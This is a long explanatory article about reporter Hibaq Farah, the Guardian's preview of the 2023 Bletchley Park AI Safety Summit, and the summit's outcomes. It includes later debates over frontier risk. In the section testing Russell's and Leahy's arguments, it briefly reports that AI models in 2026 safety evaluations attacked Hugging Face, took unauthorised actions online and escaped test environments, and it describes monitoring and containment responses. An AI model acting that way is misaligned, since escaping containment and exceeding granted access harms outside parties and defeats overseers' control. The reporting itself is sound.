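# Hibaq Farah and the Guardian's coverage of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

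## The reporter and the summit

Hibaq Farah is a journalist from London who covered technology for the Guardian in autumn 2023, when the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. Ministers, AI companies and researchers met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site in Milton Keynes, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The only summit article known to carry Farah's name is a report on Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, published on the eve of the meeting. Farah shared the byline with her colleagues Dan Milmo and Kiran Stacey, and it does not show who wrote or reported which part.

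Farah had been the Guardian's UK technology reporter for about ten weeks when the summit opened. Ahmed (2023), in *Farah becomes U.K. tech reporter at The Guardian*, reported the appointment on 20 August and listed the brief as artificial intelligence, big tech, social media platforms and the internet. Farah had joined the paper as an editorial intern in July 2019, then won a Scott Trust Bursary, the Guardian's award for trainee journalists, and took a master's degree in interactive journalism at City University with a thesis on how young people use TikTok. Farah then worked on several desks and as a general reporter.

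At some point after the summit, Farah joined the opinion section of the New York Times as an editor on its audience team. Talking Biz News published the note in which Liriel Higa, the section's director of audience, introduced Farah to colleagues. Higa mentioned Farah's reporting on AI but wrote more about Farah's coverage of social media, including work on harmful recommender systems (the software that chooses what a user sees next) and an investigation into moderation at TikTok.

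### From London Tech Week to Bletchley Park

The plan for a summit became public on 7 June 2023. Five days later Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, made the case for it to technology founders and investors in a speech the government published as *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). Most of the speech promoted Britain as a place to start and fund companies, and safety was part of that pitch. Sunak argued that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning of extreme risks, so a country that wanted to lead on AI also had to lead on AI safety. He likened the planned meeting to the UN's COP climate conferences and hoped to make Britain "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". The government had put £100 million into an expert taskforce, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research.

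By September the subject had narrowed. On the 4th the government published five objectives for the summit, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later reprinted. The first four were a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", international collaboration on its safety, measures for individual organisations, and joint research. Only the fifth, showing how safe development would let people use AI for good, focused on benefits. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), published on 25 September, set out the summit's scope and explained the term "frontier AI".

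In 2023, the British government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones then available. The definition that governments agreed at Bletchley covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems, built for particular tasks, whose abilities could cause harm. It sets no fixed technical threshold, so what counts as frontier AI changes as models improve, and a model at the frontier in November 2023 is now far behind it.

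The choice of subject also meant that the summit was mainly about frontier risk rather than present harm. Frontier risk is the serious harm that people expect from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Present harm is the damage that systems already in use do through biased decisions, disinformation, surveillance or the treatment of workers. The two categories overlap. Disinformation was a familiar problem in 2023, but governments at Bletchley also listed it among the risks that frontier systems might amplify.

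Sunak set out the government's case in full on 26 October at the Royal Society, in a speech published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The government had just released its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak listed easier routes to chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and then, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", a complete loss of control over AI. He said nobody needed to lose sleep over that last risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very grave and many of AI's own developers were giving the warning.

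Sunak proposed that the state learn to test AI models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". He did not propose legislation. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly from a general preference for innovation and partly because, as Sunak put it, nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. This was quite different from June's talk of a home for regulation. It also left an obvious gap, since testing requires access to the models, and Sunak described that access as something the companies had granted out of trust, without proposing a legal power to demand it.

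In the same speech, Sunak defended the invitation to China. He acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude Beijing, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. On the morning the summit opened, The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that Downing Street was still defending the decision. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

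### Guests and absentees

The guest list was deliberately short. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped lead the planning, wrote in early October that about 100 people would attend, split roughly between cabinet ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. The UK government later estimated that attendance was closer to 150. Groups that were not invited protested.

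The UK government's official list of 31 October, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides Britain's, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, and seven multilateral organisations. There were about 150 people for some 120 bodies, so most bodies can have sent only one person. The governments included the United States, China, India, Japan, France, Germany, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Among the companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Elon Musk's new firm xAI, with Alibaba and Tencent from China and the chipmaker Nvidia. The civil society groups came from both sides of the argument over priorities, and included the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety, which campaign on extreme risks, and the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic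 Justice League, which are known for their work on present harm.

Fewer heads of government attended. Joe Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris, who was due to attend only the second day, and The Irish News reported that Justin Trudeau of Canada, Emmanuel Macron of France and Olaf Scholz of Germany were also unlikely to attend. Downing Street denied that this was a snub. Giorgia Meloni of Italy attended, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also listed Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, among the "political heavyweights" present. Musk took part too, and Sunak arranged to speak with him publicly on the Thursday night, after the formal business ended.

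### How many countries signed

On the first day, the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks and cooperation over them. Reports differ on the number of governments. The UK government (2023) counted 28 countries plus the European Union in its press release of 1 November. PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* includes the EU in its total of "twenty-eight governments".

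*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union at the end. So the press release was right, and a count that includes the EU should come to 29. Part of the confusion probably comes from a note under the list, which extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers, so the EU counts as a country in the document.

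The attendance list can also mislead. With Britain added, it includes 28 governments, the same number as the original Declaration, but New Zealand appears only on the attendance list and Chile only in the Declaration. New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, bringing the current total to 29 countries and the EU. Countries are commonly said to have "signed" the Declaration, but the published text has no signatures, only a list of "the countries represented".

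### What the summit produced

Sunak left Bletchley claiming that the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Associated Press), but the texts of the agreements are more modest.

In the Declaration, governments began by acknowledging that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there, including bias and threats to privacy. They called these issues "critically important". They then said that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because systems might not behave as their makers intended, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their programme of work concerned frontier AI. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop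 policies to match, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances".

The Declaration is not regulation and does not bind anyone to specific actions. In it, the governments "resolve", "affirm", "welcome" and "encourage". They placed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that build frontier models, but only encouraged those companies to provide "context-appropriate transparency". The Declaration contains no penalties, no inspection body and no level of capability at which a developer must stop. The nearest thing to a deadline is the closing hope of meeting again in 2024. The text still had some diplomatic value, because the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

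A smaller group reached the arrangement on testing a day later. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China, Alibaba or Tencent. The participants accepted that developers should test their own models and that governments had a growing role in making sure outsiders also tested them, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society.

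The UK government wrote in its summary of the summit that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement on testing is weaker. In it, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in the ability to test, and "will plan to collaborate" on methods and on sharing results. Nothing in it obliges a company to hand over a model or allows a government to block one that performs badly in tests.

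Some participants wanted to go further, and the UK government recorded their suggestions as matters for later summits. These included putting the voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and treating a model as dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise. Participants also debated open-source models, weighing innovation and transparency against particular safety risks. Many wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as those at the frontier, but the summit's main agreements on testing and research were about the frontier.

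Britain's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models, which Sunak launched on 2 November. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it put the existing Frontier AI Taskforce "on a permanent footing". The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to work with it. Its first task was to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024. In February 2025 the next government, under Keir Starmer, renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

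The summit also led to a scientific report. Sunak had proposed a global panel of experts inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, with members nominated by the governments and organisations at the summit. In the end, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led a writing group, and a panel of national representatives advised it. The British science and technology department commissioned the work, and the group published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

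South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024. The Paris summit took place in February 2025, some months later than planned, with "Action" replacing "Safety" in its title. India held a fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

The AI Security Institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since a reorganisation in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In November the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester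 Compact" on human control of AI, with independent experts checking how developers manage the risks. For now, Burnham is asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shows.

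## The article Farah co-wrote on the eve of the summit

"Nick Clegg compares AI clamour to 'moral panic' in 80s over video games" appeared on the Guardian's website on the eve of the summit and in print on 1 November 2023, the day the meeting opened. Farah wrote it with Dan Milmo, the paper's global technology editor, and Kiran Stacey, a political correspondent. They began the short preview with new remarks from Clegg, then explained who was going to Bletchley Park, what the arguments there would be about and what the government wanted from the meeting.

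### Clegg and the expected resistance

Clegg was an obvious lead for a British paper. He had been deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, in coalition with the Conservatives, and was now attending a Conservative prime minister's summit as an executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Speaking at an event in London, Clegg said: "I remember the 80s. There was this moral panic about video games." He gave radio, the bicycle and the internet as other examples. PC Gamer, which took its quotations from the Guardian, also reproduced his broader remarks that new technologies always lead to hype and that predictions about what is just around the corner often do not come true in the way that the people "most steeped in it" believe. The Times had the remarks too, since *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) credited both papers.

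The headline quotes only the words "moral panic" from Clegg. "Clamour" is the Guardian's own, slightly dismissive word for the public argument about AI. Sub-editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the word is poor evidence about any of the three reporters.

Milmo, Stacey and Farah then judged, without attributing the view to a source, that officials at the summit would meet resistance from the industry. This is the most interpretive step in the article, because it treats one executive's scepticism as a sign of how companies would behave over the next two days.

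Clegg's remarks are decent evidence of Meta's attitude but weak evidence of other companies' attitudes. Hogg placed him "among a minority of tech execs" who backed AI without reservation, which would make Meta an outlier, and pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI had joined hundreds of experts in a public warning that May. But a company can warn about a technology and still object to anything that would delay its next model, so the reporters could be right about the industry's resistance even if most executives disagreed with Clegg about the danger.

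The reporters also covered who was coming to Bletchley Park and who was staying away. Such coverage was common that week. The Press Association noted, in a report on the radio station LBC's website, that "a lot of focus" had been on whom the government could attract. The Guardian reporters' account of attendance draws on announcements and published lists, so readers can check it without trusting the reporters' judgement.

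### Which risks got a speaker

In the passage on risk, the reporters separated short-term dangers from longer-term ones. They gave present harm one sentence and attributed the concern to "some", without naming anyone. The two critics they quoted by name, Stuart Russell and Connor Leahy, are known for fearing what more advanced systems could do.

Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he calls the phrase "making AI safe" "a conceptual trap", because it assumes that AI systems simply arrive and that researchers must then find a way to tame them. He compares this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and people being told to make whatever is inside safe. He proposes instead that people build only systems that come with mathematical guarantees of benefiting them. The London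 Futurists podcast episode he appeared on that December, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*, took its title from the same argument.

Leahy ran Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety. In October, London Futurists' *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy* had introduced him as one of the hundred or so people going to the summit. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, a topic near the extreme of the frontier end of the debate.

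The fourth person quoted was Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, who spoke for the government. Her department was organising the summit, and she opened it the next morning. In her opening speech (*Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology, Michelle Donelan, opens*), she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment" and described the task as developing AI "as a force for good".

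The article has four named speakers: an executive from a large technology company, a professor, the head of a small AI company and a minister. None came from a civil society group or a trade union, and none spoke as someone already harmed by an AI system. All four had a connection to the summit. Donelan was a host, Clegg and Leahy were going, and Russell's university was on the UK government's list of confirmed participants. The reporters quoted critics from outside government, but nobody from the groups the government had left out.

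This choice of speakers affects how Clegg's remarks about video games and bicycles read, because he did not say which fears about AI he meant. Alongside Russell and Leahy, he seems to be dismissing the fear that people will lose control of very powerful machines. The PC Gamer writer responded to the same remarks by citing job losses, deepfakes and wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, and in that article Clegg seems to be dismissing harm that was already happening. A reader of the Guardian's version would think the main dispute was over whether advanced AI was dangerous. Only the sentence credited to "some" mentions the dispute over whether the summit was about the right dangers.

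The UK government had set a similar scope in its introduction to the summit, writing that the meeting would concentrate on misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to other forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. It added that it did not mean to minimise those risks and wanted to avoid duplicating work under way elsewhere.

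It was natural for reporters previewing a meeting about frontier AI to call people who worry about frontier AI, but the meeting's restriction to that subject was itself news. On 30 October a coalition led by The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation that works on democracy and data rights, held a "People's Summit for AI Safety" in London. In The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), the organisers accused the government of ignoring "the current, immediate harm AI is causing people today" and criticised the leading role of big technology companies at Bletchley Park.

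In a statement dated 1 November, The Citizens (2023) also criticised Clegg, writing that when he came to town for Meta with promises about online safety, "you know the fox is guarding the hen house". That statement probably came too late for the article, which was published the evening before, but the press release of 30 October came in time. The government's list of participants, updated on 31 October, also included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, and the Mozilla Foundation. The Guardian could have found someone to quote by name on present harm at short notice.

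The article presents some concerns through a named person and others only as a general worry, but this doesn't mean the reporters considered present harm unimportant. An editor may have cut a quotation to shorten the piece, or someone the reporters called may not have replied before the deadline. One short preview is also a poor sample of the Guardian's coverage, since the paper published several articles on the summit that week.

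### Money for Africa and a request to slow down

The reporters included one announcement about the benefits of AI, a British pledge of £38 million for AI projects in poorer countries. *UK pledges £38 million for AI projects including labs in Africa* (Lloyd, 2023) gave the same figure in the Independent at 12:01 a.m. on 1 November, which suggests the Foreign Office had briefed newspapers in advance.

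The £38 million was Britain's share of an £80 million programme, according to the UK Government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). The partners included Canada, the United States and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, and the programme would start in sub-Saharan Africa. Over five years, they planned to pay for postgraduate training and support developers whose data represented the continent accurately. Britain aimed to create or expand at least eight AI research labs at African universities, help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI, and bring the technology to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages. This was ordinary development policy and had little to do with the dangers on the summit's agenda, but it fit the fifth of the government's published objectives, on using AI for good. It also gave ministers something positive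 to announce on a day otherwise devoted to catastrophic risks.

Milmo, Stacey and Farah reported that one of officials' aims was to persuade the companies developing AI to slow down. They named no official as the source.

None of the UK government's five published objectives mentions slowing development. The closest is the third, on "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take" to make frontier AI safer. A slower release schedule could count as such a measure, but so could better security or more testing, and a company could adopt either without delaying anything. The governments at Bletchley Park did not ask for a slowdown in the Declaration either.

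That leaves at least two explanations. Officials may have privately hoped to slow AI development but kept this out of print because it would have seemed at odds with Sunak's promise "not to rush to regulate" and his pitch to technology investors. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had already called for a moratorium on advanced AI development in an open letter that March. Or someone may have described a looser hope, such as that companies would test their models more carefully before release, which became "slow down" by the time it was printed. Newspapers often grant anonymity to officials who discuss a negotiation before it starts. There is nothing improper in this, but it means outsiders cannot tell how senior the source was or how many people in government shared the view. The claim is best treated as a report of what some officials hoped for, not as British policy.

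It matters to the rest of the article, though, because the reporters' forecast of resistance makes most sense if the government really did intend to ask for something costly. Companies had a strong reason to fight a request to delay their products, but little reason to fight a request for a shared understanding of risk.

### What the byline allows a reader to attribute to Farah

The Guardian credited three people with the article. One reporter may attend a speech while another talks to officials and a third collects reactions, and any of them, or an editor, may then combine the material. The person named third may have contributed anything from a single phone call to most of the text. The order of the names does not show who did what, because newspapers order bylines differently and seldom explain how.

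It is therefore accurate to write that Milmo, Stacey and Farah reported Clegg's comparison, or that Farah co-wrote the article, but not that Farah interviewed Russell, predicted industry resistance or decided to leave out civil society groups. The byline does not show who contributed which parts. Stacey covered politics and may have spoken to the officials. Farah had experience of reporting on Meta and may have contributed the Clegg material. The Benton Institute, an American organisation that follows communications policy, lists under Farah's name an article on how Meta's ban on news in Canada was affecting people during that summer's wildfires.

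Farah has no other known byline on a summit article from that autumn. Wikipedia's *AI Safety Summit 2023* cites two of the Guardian's main reports from the first day, one on the Declaration and one collecting participants' remarks, and credits them only to Stacey and Milmo.

Farah's report of 30 August 2023 on chatbot security is much easier to attribute, because Farah wrote it alone. It covered a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on digital security. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, set out the warning in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, addressed to businesses building products on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He wrote that the technical community did not yet fully understand the models' capabilities or vulnerabilities, that outsiders could manipulate them, and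 that there was no certain defence. He advised businesses to treat the models like unfinished software and to be wary of letting them handle customers' transactions. The warning concerned a weakness in products that companies were already selling, rather than the speculative dangers that Russell and Leahy had in mind two months later.

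## Testing the arguments the article reported

In a short preview, Milmo, Stacey and Farah had room for only a little of the longer arguments that Clegg, Russell and Leahy were drawing on. The three years since have produced a fair amount of evidence about those arguments and about the government's reported hope of slowing AI development.

### Bicycles, video games and AI

Clegg argued from history that new technologies attract too much zeal and too much pessimism, and that the past alarms he listed were overdone. He saw AI as another such technology, so he thought the public should doubt forecasts that it is about to change everything, and governments should not presume that the people building it are dangerous. In remarks that Hogg collected, Clegg also complained of a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo one another with outlandish disasters.

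Clegg chose his examples from alarms that he thought had faded. Someone who started from lead and asbestos could argue just as easily that early warnings tend to be right. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, when the product was new, and most countries took more than half a century to remove it. The internet, one of Clegg's own examples, is an awkward choice for an executive of Facebook's owner. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta's social media products harmful to children, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune carried. One verdict does not vindicate every fear of the 1990s, but alarm about the internet has not faded the way alarm about bicycles did.

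Even a fair sample of past alarms would not settle whether AI is more like the bicycle, which proved largely harmless, or leaded petrol, which did not, and Clegg assumed the answer. Parents and politicians led the panic about video games, while the people alarmed about AI include many who build it. Clegg replied that those "most steeped in it" get carried away. The science writer Philip Ball defended that view in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

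Meta also had an interest in light regulation. It had released its language model Llama 2 in July 2023 for others to use and modify, and strict rules on powerful models could have wrecked that strategy. *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* (Dunn, 2026) described Clegg as Facebook's most senior lobbyist from 2018 to 2025. Meta's interest is a good reason to check what Clegg said, but it does not make him wrong. People suspected the other side's motives too. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, suggested that many large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

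The best defence of Clegg relies little on the history. It holds that people who want to restrict an activity should offer some evidence that it is dangerous, and that past false alarms are a reason to insist on it. That seems right, but the amount of evidence should depend on the restriction. A duty to let outsiders test a model needs much less evidence than a ban, especially when the companies hold most of the relevant information. Anyone who takes the demand for evidence seriously has a reason to support the state testing that Sunak was proposing.

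### Who was wrong about the speed of progress

Clegg's doubts about forecasts are easier to check. He had a good example in 2023, when the United States was short of truck drivers even though people had predicted that automation would eliminate them within ten years. That July he had called large language models "quite stupid" on BBC radio. The headline of LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023) came from another comment he made that month.

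The more recent record is much worse for him. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The progress they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

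The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize class, which includes some of the most famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow, in September 2026. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

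Other scorecards are less dramatic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress and worried about catastrophe. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They guessed too high on one coding test and too low on a cybersecurity test, and they expected about half the revenue that the leading companies reached. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* grades a scenario written to show especially fast progress. On one measure of coding ability, AI had moved at about two-thirds of the pace in the scenario's original graph, which contained an error, and slightly faster than in a corrected model. People who knew AI well made mistakes, but over these two years they were a better guide than outsiders who discounted what they heard.

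These forecasts covered only a year or two, mostly on tests with clear scores, and the example of the truck drivers is still a good reason to be wary of longer and vaguer predictions. Todd also found no large effects on economic output or employment so far, as he and most forecasters had expected. That fits a more careful version of Clegg's view, held by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that society will absorb AI gradually, as it absorbed electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

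Fast progress also doesn't prove that the feared harms will follow. A system can solve a famous mathematics problem without threatening its users. Epoch AI's survey included one question more relevant to harm, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. Forecasters put the chance at 30%, and it happened. At least one dangerous ability therefore came sooner than a fairly worried group expected, although the rating describes the help a model could give, not any damage done.

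Clegg left Meta at the start of 2025 and is now a partner at the investment firm Hiro Capital. His views have changed less than one might expect. In Newsio's *Chance of AI market correction is pretty high* (2025), he doubts superintelligence but insists that the technology would survive a crash. In October 2026 he called tech leaders' warnings "apocalyptic hyperbole" and dismissed as "just nonsense" the idea of a Terminator-style robot that would "zap us all" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). The comparison with past panics is also still being made, as in the American writer Michael Lind's essay *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026).

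Clegg has since changed his position on regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reported him telling a conference in Amsterdam that voluntary self-regulation was "not going to work". He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, though not necessarily tests before release. He also called the EU's AI Act "a dog's dinner", so he has not come to support regulation in general. Sunak had used the same phrase about homework to justify the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, a week before Clegg made light of the alarm.

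### Russell and safety by design

Russell's objection to building AI first and making it safe later depends on the claims that developers do not understand their systems well enough to do this reliably, and that failures get more serious as the systems become more capable.

Events in the summer of 2026 were evidence for this objection, because people testing AI models for dangerous behaviour failed to contain it. In July an OpenAI safety evaluation turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Slamming on the brakes* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, added that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own tests that month. In early August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that both companies' newest models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation.

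*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards in OpenAI's response: monitoring, security measures and alignment, meaning work to make a system behave as people intend. Russell would criticise the first two, which watch and contain a model that may misbehave. But OpenAI also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout. This is a step towards Russell's position because it addresses safety while the model is being built, though it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee he wants.

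On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Astra, was far more likely than its predecessor to respect explicit safety restrictions. If that improvement holds up outside tests, ordinary training can make systems safer without mathematical proofs, and Russell's position looks too strict. But on 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment. That favours Russell, as does the AI Security Institute's November warning about the limits of current safety methods.

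Russell's proposal is harder to defend, because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose system with the guarantees he asks for. A proof applies to a formal description, and "benefits people" is very hard to define formally. Engineers in other fields have also made dangerous machines much safer by studying accidents and adding protections. Cars existed for decades before most drivers had seat belts. Russell can reply that this only works while the accidents are small enough to learn from. The evidence so far supports his complaint about current practice much better than it supports his alternative.

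### Leahy and consent

Leahy's argument is more political. A few private companies are building something they themselves describe as a possible catastrophe. The harm would fall on everyone, and nobody has asked the public to accept the risk. Since it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their consent, the companies have no right to decide alone to continue. Fortune (2023) reported that signatories of the March 2023 open letter similarly wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman dismissed the letter as "foolish".

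One could resist this argument by denying that the risk is grave. In another essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called human extinction by AI a story that the industry had imposed on the public. If so, the companies' warnings are poor evidence of danger. But this objection does little to help a company that keeps issuing those warnings. The company can either withdraw them or explain why the public should have no say.

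A better objection is that modern societies almost never obtain each person's consent to a risk, such as that of living under a flight path. Governments decide on everyone's behalf, and the governments at Bletchley Park heard the warnings and agreed no binding rules there. On this view, Leahy's complaint is really against governments. He could answer that a government can consent for its citizens only if it knows what it is agreeing to, and in 2023 ministers depended on the companies for access to the models.

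The Hugging Face attack is a concrete example of the argument, since the test harmed a company that wasn't part of it. According to The Straits Times, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited evidence in November 2026 that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. Neither event was close to a catastrophe, but both harmed people who had no part in building or testing the system.

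It is less clear what the public wants. According to Epoch AI, about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technological change as their country's most important problem in 2025, well below the 2% that forecasters expected. A year later Clegg described an "almost pitchfork rebellion" and pointed to cancelled data centre projects. Some of that anger is probably about electricity bills and land rather than existential risk.

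In October 2023 Leahy also warned that the companies would capture the summit, bending a public process towards their own interests. The outcome is consistent with this, since the companies left with voluntary commitments and no new legal duties. But Sunak had already ruled out a rush to regulate, so the result would probably have been similar without capture. The institute Sunak founded has since published embarrassing findings about OpenAI and Anthropic, which a captured body would be unlikely to do.

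Companies can also capture a process by asking for rules that suit them, which worried Ng. Anthropic's warnings in 2026 revived that suspicion. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) wrote that people should take the warnings seriously but not let them become cover for entrenching American laboratories.

### Asking companies to slow down

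Officials reportedly wanted to slow AI development, presumably because models were improving faster than anyone's ability to check them and a slower pace would give the checkers time to catch up. But no company agreed at the summit to delay a model.

The clearest slowdown came almost three years later, from a company acting on its own rules. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the resulting delay. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and did not mention any government request. Forkast called it the first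 time a leading laboratory had stopped its largest training effort over safety.

OpenAI's pause was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, whereas the 2023 open letter had asked for a six-month pause. Still, OpenAI reported delays to its research and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It paused training again after the second escape in September.

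Outsiders could not easily verify any of this. Liu reported that online commenters suspected the pause was marketing, or that laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed by its growth, which gave it reason both to avoid a delay and to want a respectable excuse for one. But the attack on Hugging Face was real, so the company did not need to invent a problem.

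Its rivals did not follow. Anthropic had called in June for a global pause in AI development, but Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described it insisting in August that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. The two positions are compatible, because a company may want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

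The best argument for what British officials reportedly wanted in 2023 is that a company slowing down alone risks handing the lead to a competitor, and only governments can apply the same limit to every company. By September 2026, though, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was emphasising protection. Kamal Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Narayan wanted Britain to take a lead in addressing the technology's threats.

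## How the Guardian and other British outlets framed the summit

A dispute over the government's focus on frontier risk ran through coverage of the Bletchley Park summit. Critics said this focus had pushed present harms aside and helped the companies that build the largest models. Defenders said nobody else was handling frontier risk. Some journalists made the dispute their main subject, while others treated it as background to a diplomatic event.

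### The complaint about the agenda

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) includes the letter's main passages. Three groups organised the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights; and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO signed it.

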